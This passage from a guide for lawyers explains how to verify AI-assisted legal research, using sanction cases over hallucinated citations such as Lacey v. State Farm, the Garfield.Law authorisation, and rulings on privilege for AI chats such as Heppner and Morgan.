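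Software then runs the mechanical checks on every citation in the combined list, and a person handles any it can't match. Coale (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use*, draws two more warning signs from *Fletcher*: an AI system repeatedly citing the same case for similar-sounding points, and a quotation that seems too good to be true. He advises looking into these immediately instead of waiting for a final check. Coale also sensibly recommends Westlaw's research product over a general chatbot, but the false quotations in *Farris* came from Westlaw's own AI system, so all of these checks are still necessary with a better tool.

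The lawyer now opens each source she will rely on. In *Post*, she reads the facts and the paragraphs around the sentence on mutuality. She writes the holding in a sentence of her own before she compares it with the AI's summary. If the two differ, she goes back to the opinion.

She also writes the part that applies the law to the facts, setting out which customers or secrets the employer might still need to protect and how a Rochester judge might weigh them against a year out of work. Once she has a draft, she can ask an AI system for the employer's best reply and for help with the wording. She then compares the versions line by line, looking for conclusions that have become firmer or weaker, and runs the citation check again.

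Finally, a named lawyer signs. The Upper Tribunal's claim form for judicial review now includes a useful test for this step, which requires the lawyer to confirm that each cited authority exists, that a reader can find it with the citation given, and that it supports the proposition of law. The third part is the most demanding because somebody must have read the source. The form does not cover missing authorities, so the signer should also confirm that someone searched for contrary decisions, and when.

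### What an internal note can skip

Suppose a partner wants to know by lunchtime whether the manager's case is worth taking. The note doesn't need formatted citations, exact page numbers for background points or a second reader. The search for contrary authority may need only one starting point, and the note's writer can check just a sample of the background citations. But someone still has to read *Frank*, run it through a citator and confirm that New York law governs, because an error in any of these steps would make the note misleading.

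A court filing needs every check on every authority, even those cited for routine points. The invented citations in *Dec v. Mullin* were in the section on the standard of review, which lawyers often copy from one brief to the next. A letter of advice to the manager deserves nearly as much checking, because she may change jobs because of it and nobody will be looking for mistakes in it, as an opponent might with a brief.

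Someone may later paste a lightly checked note into a brief, so the note should begin by stating what AI contributed and which checks remain.

### *Lacey v. State Farm*: research that changed hands

In the insurance case *Lacey v. State Farm*, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) had appointed a retired magistrate judge, Michael Wilner, as special master to handle disputes about evidence. A lawyer at Ellis George, one of two firms representing the plaintiff, used several AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to the other firm, K&L Gates, whose lawyers worked it into the brief. They didn't know that AI had produced the research, and they didn't ask. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing.

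About nine of the 27 citations in the ten-page brief were wrong in some way, and at least two of the authorities did not exist. The brief also included a long quotation that strongly supported the plaintiff and attributed it to a real case, *National Steel Products*, but the quotation does not appear in that opinion.

A small spot check would probably have exposed the problem. If someone at K&L Gates had opened five of the 27 authorities at random, they would have had about an 89% chance of finding at least one of the nine bad citations. If only one citation had been bad, the same check would have found it less than 19% of the time. Sampling is a quick way to reject bad research from elsewhere, but a clean sample doesn't justify filing without checking the rest.

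The firms had a second chance to catch the errors when Wilner emailed the lawyers about two authorities he could not find. They sent back a revised brief the same day, without those two citations but with about half a dozen other AI errors, and thanked him for catching what they had "inadvertently included". Two invented authorities should have made everyone distrust the other 25 citations. This is why, when nobody can find a citation, the table calls for rechecking the whole draft and not only the sentence that citation supports.

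Wilner struck the briefs, denied the plaintiff the evidence she had sought, and ordered the firms to pay $31,100. He accepted that she was not at fault, but she still lost the motion. He also wrote that the authorities had persuaded him, or at least intrigued him, until he looked them up, and that he had almost included them in an order.

Wilner's view that no competent lawyer should "out-source research and writing" to AI goes further than the case requires. The Upper Tribunal, by contrast, called specialist legal software "of enormous benefit" to trained professionals in focused research. If the outline had disclosed the use of AI at the top, K&L Gates would have had a reason to check it, but a firm should check outside research with or without such a disclosure.

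Corrections need the same care as the original document. Chambers and Partners' *What are the risks of using AI for law firms* describes how the firm Pinsent Masons gave an English court references containing hallucinations, then used AI to write an explanatory letter that was still wrong. After an error comes to light, a person should recheck every authority in the document and then write the correction.

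### What the lawyer needs to see on the screen

Good software makes these checks quicker. It is safer for the software to pick out and verify quotations before it writes, as the court assistant in Los Angeles did. A model that writes a paragraph first and then looks for support may cite a passage that is only roughly on the same subject.

That order prevents invented quotations but not selective ones. Wachtler's sentence on mutuality is genuine but misleading without the surrounding text. The screen should therefore show each passage with the paragraphs before and after it, and label it as the court's words, a party's argument or a dissent.

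Each sentence of the draft should have its support beside it, including when there is none. For the manager's memo, three lines might look like this:

| Sentence in the draft | What appears beside it |
|---|---|
| "In Rochester, dismissal alone does not void a non-compete." | The passage from *Frank*, the text around it, and the date of the last citator check |
| "We found no later Court of Appeals decision on the point." | The words and date of each search, and the databases it covered |
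| "The employer may still have customers to protect." | No source: an inference from the client's account |

The second line tells the lawyer where to look again, though it would be easy to leave out because a failed search produces nothing to link to. An honest list of failed searches is also more useful than a percentage for the model's confidence. Nielsen and her co-authors cite earlier research in which models' confidence did not match how often they were right.

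The same paper recommends tools that keep the full text on the screen and fade the less important words. One of them, GP-TSM, shows a passage in ordinary black type when its AI can't confidently tell the core from the detail, so the reader loses some help but does not get false guidance. Even so, such a tool could fade the pensions in *Post*, so a lawyer should use it to navigate an opinion and then read the decisive pages without fading.

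The paper mainly criticizes chat windows because they show one answer and hide how easily it could have been different. Its example is *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance*, in which Judge Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". He published their answers with his separate opinion. Bard's answer was equivocal, and Google had replaced Bard with Gemini three months before the decision.

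In March 2025, Nielsen and colleagues asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 the question ten times each. GPT-4's answers all said or leaned towards yes, while Gemini's all leaned towards no. They used ChainForge, a free tool that sends one question to several models many times and saves the questions and answers in a dated file. With ChainForge, Newsom could have seen the disagreement and others could have repeated his test, but nobody can now tell whether Bard's one answer was typical.

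Ten matching answers would not have settled the meaning of "landscaping" either. The paper warns that consistent answers can still be wrong, and that when they are, they can lead people to doubt beliefs that were right. It also suggests that judges may turn to AI mainly in hard cases, when dictionaries and precedents haven't resolved the question and there is little left to check the answer against. This is a hypothesis, supported by a study of child protection workers who relied more on an algorithm when they were unsure. The paper's authors helped develop some of the tools they recommend, and they have not yet tested whether these help judges reach better decisions. For the manager's lawyer, repeated answers are most useful as a warning. If models disagree about how far *Post* reaches, she knows the memo has to discuss both readings.

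### Garfield.Law: an AI firm that may not propose case law

In 2025, England's solicitors' regulator authorised Garfield.Law, the first purely AI-based firm it had allowed to provide legal services. Businesses upload invoices and contracts, and the system drafts the letters and court documents they need to recover debts of up to £10,000. To prevent false citations, the regulator does not allow the system to propose case law.

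The SRA confirms that the system "will not be able to propose relevant case law", which it calls a high-risk area for language models. The system takes a step only after the client approves it, and named solicitors are responsible for all its outputs. The Law Gazette reports that the regulator imposed the case law limit and client approval as conditions.

The limit matters little in debt claims, because most of them depend on what the parties agreed and who paid. Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* describes Garfield's first reported victory, a £7,000 claim for a freelance consultant's fees that depended on an oral agreement. The system drafted the claim, the response to the defence and four witness statements, and a human barrister argued the case. The same limit would make the system useless to the sales manager, because she needs to know which case governs.

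A client's approval also checks something different from a solicitor's. The consultant knew what she had agreed with her customer, but could not be expected to know whether the claim left out something the judge would need. In a television test, Garfield and a trainee solicitor each prepared a builder's claim for £4,500. The trainee took four hours and cost £1,080, while Garfield took less than ten minutes and cost £120. The trainee's supervisor, who did not know who had drafted which, preferred the trainee's documents because they included more information. One pair of documents proves little, but a ban on case law does not prevent omissions.

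Accounts of human checking at Garfield differ. In Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*, the firm's founder, Philip Young, says that a qualified solicitor checks each document before it goes out. Young was doing this himself at the time and planned to recruit others if the volume grew too large. Owens (2026), in *A British AI law firm just won a court case*, writes that Garfield prepared every document for the trial "without any human lawyer involvement". Both could be true if Owens means only the drafting. Clients have now started more than 600 claims. A log of who checked each document and what they changed would show how far lawyers were involved.

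### What may go into the tool

A lawyer must keep a client's information confidential. Separately, *privilege* lets a client refuse to hand over communications with her lawyer, and American courts also protect *work product*, material prepared for litigation. Typing facts into an AI tool can put all three protections at risk, and courts disagreed in 2026 about when it does.

The strictest ruling is *United States v. Heppner*. After receiving a grand jury subpoena, a criminal defendant discussed his situation with the public version of Claude, and the FBI seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. According to HSF Kramer's *New York court finds that client chats with Claude are not privileged* (2026), Judge Rakoff held that neither privilege nor work-product protection applied. O'Melveny says he relied partly on Anthropic's privacy policy, which allowed the company to train on users'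 conversations and disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Lawfare objects that a law firm does not lose privilege by storing documents in the cloud if the vendor takes reasonable steps to keep them confidential. That argument is good for a firm with a suitable contract but weaker for a consumer account whose terms allow training and disclosure.

Two other federal courts protected the AI work of people representing themselves in civil cases. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, the judge reasoned that AI programs "are tools, not persons", so using one does not reveal anything to an opponent (Paul, Weiss, *Federal courts reach different outcomes on whether AI-generated materials warrant work product*). In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado agreed, and distinguished *Heppner* as a criminal case in which the defendant had a lawyer but used the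 AI without the lawyer's involvement. The rulings therefore conflict less than they appear to. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), *Heppner* also left open whether the result would change if a lawyer used the AI, if the tool was non-public, or if a client used it on a lawyer's instructions.

*Morgan* is the most useful for designing a workflow, because it sets terms for confidential material that the other side has disclosed. Nobody in the case may put such material into an AI tool unless the provider's contract:

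- forbids it to store or use the material for training
- forbids it to pass the material on, except where the service requires this and the recipient accepts equally strict duties
- lets the user have the material deleted on request.

The user also has to keep written proof of these terms. The judge acknowledged that this rules out most free and cheap tools and so disadvantages people without lawyers. Another court went further and banned public AI tools for all material exchanged in the case, confidential or not, according to Akin Gump's *Federal courts issue diverging rulings on the use of generative AI*.

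In the United Kingdom, the Upper Tribunal stated that uploading confidential documents to an "open-source" tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain, breaches confidentiality and waives privilege. The tribunal was examining lawyers' conduct, not deciding a disputed claim to privilege. Spencer West's *Pasting away privilege* (2026) points out that such tools are in fact proprietary services. The label could mislead readers, because a truly open-source model can run on a firm's own computers without sending data out. The contract and where the data goes are better guides to whether a tool keeps documents confidential. The SRA has since issued a warning notice on AI, after 42 reports of possible misuse in a year, and the Law Society of Ireland's *SRA issues warning notice on use of AI* (2026) reports that the SRA's continuing investigations include confidentiality issues.

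For the manager's memo, the lawyer can avoid most of the confidentiality risk by leaving names out of the question. The agent needs only the city, the kind of job, the length of the restriction and the reason for the dismissal. Even these details may identify the company if few in Rochester have just closed a product line, and an agent that searches the web sends its search terms to outside sites. The contract and any severance agreement should go only into a tool whose terms the firm has read and kept on file.

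At their first meeting, the lawyer should also warn the manager not to discuss the case with a public chatbot. *Heppner* does not bind a judge in Rochester, but that judge could follow it, and the manager has no reason to take the risk.
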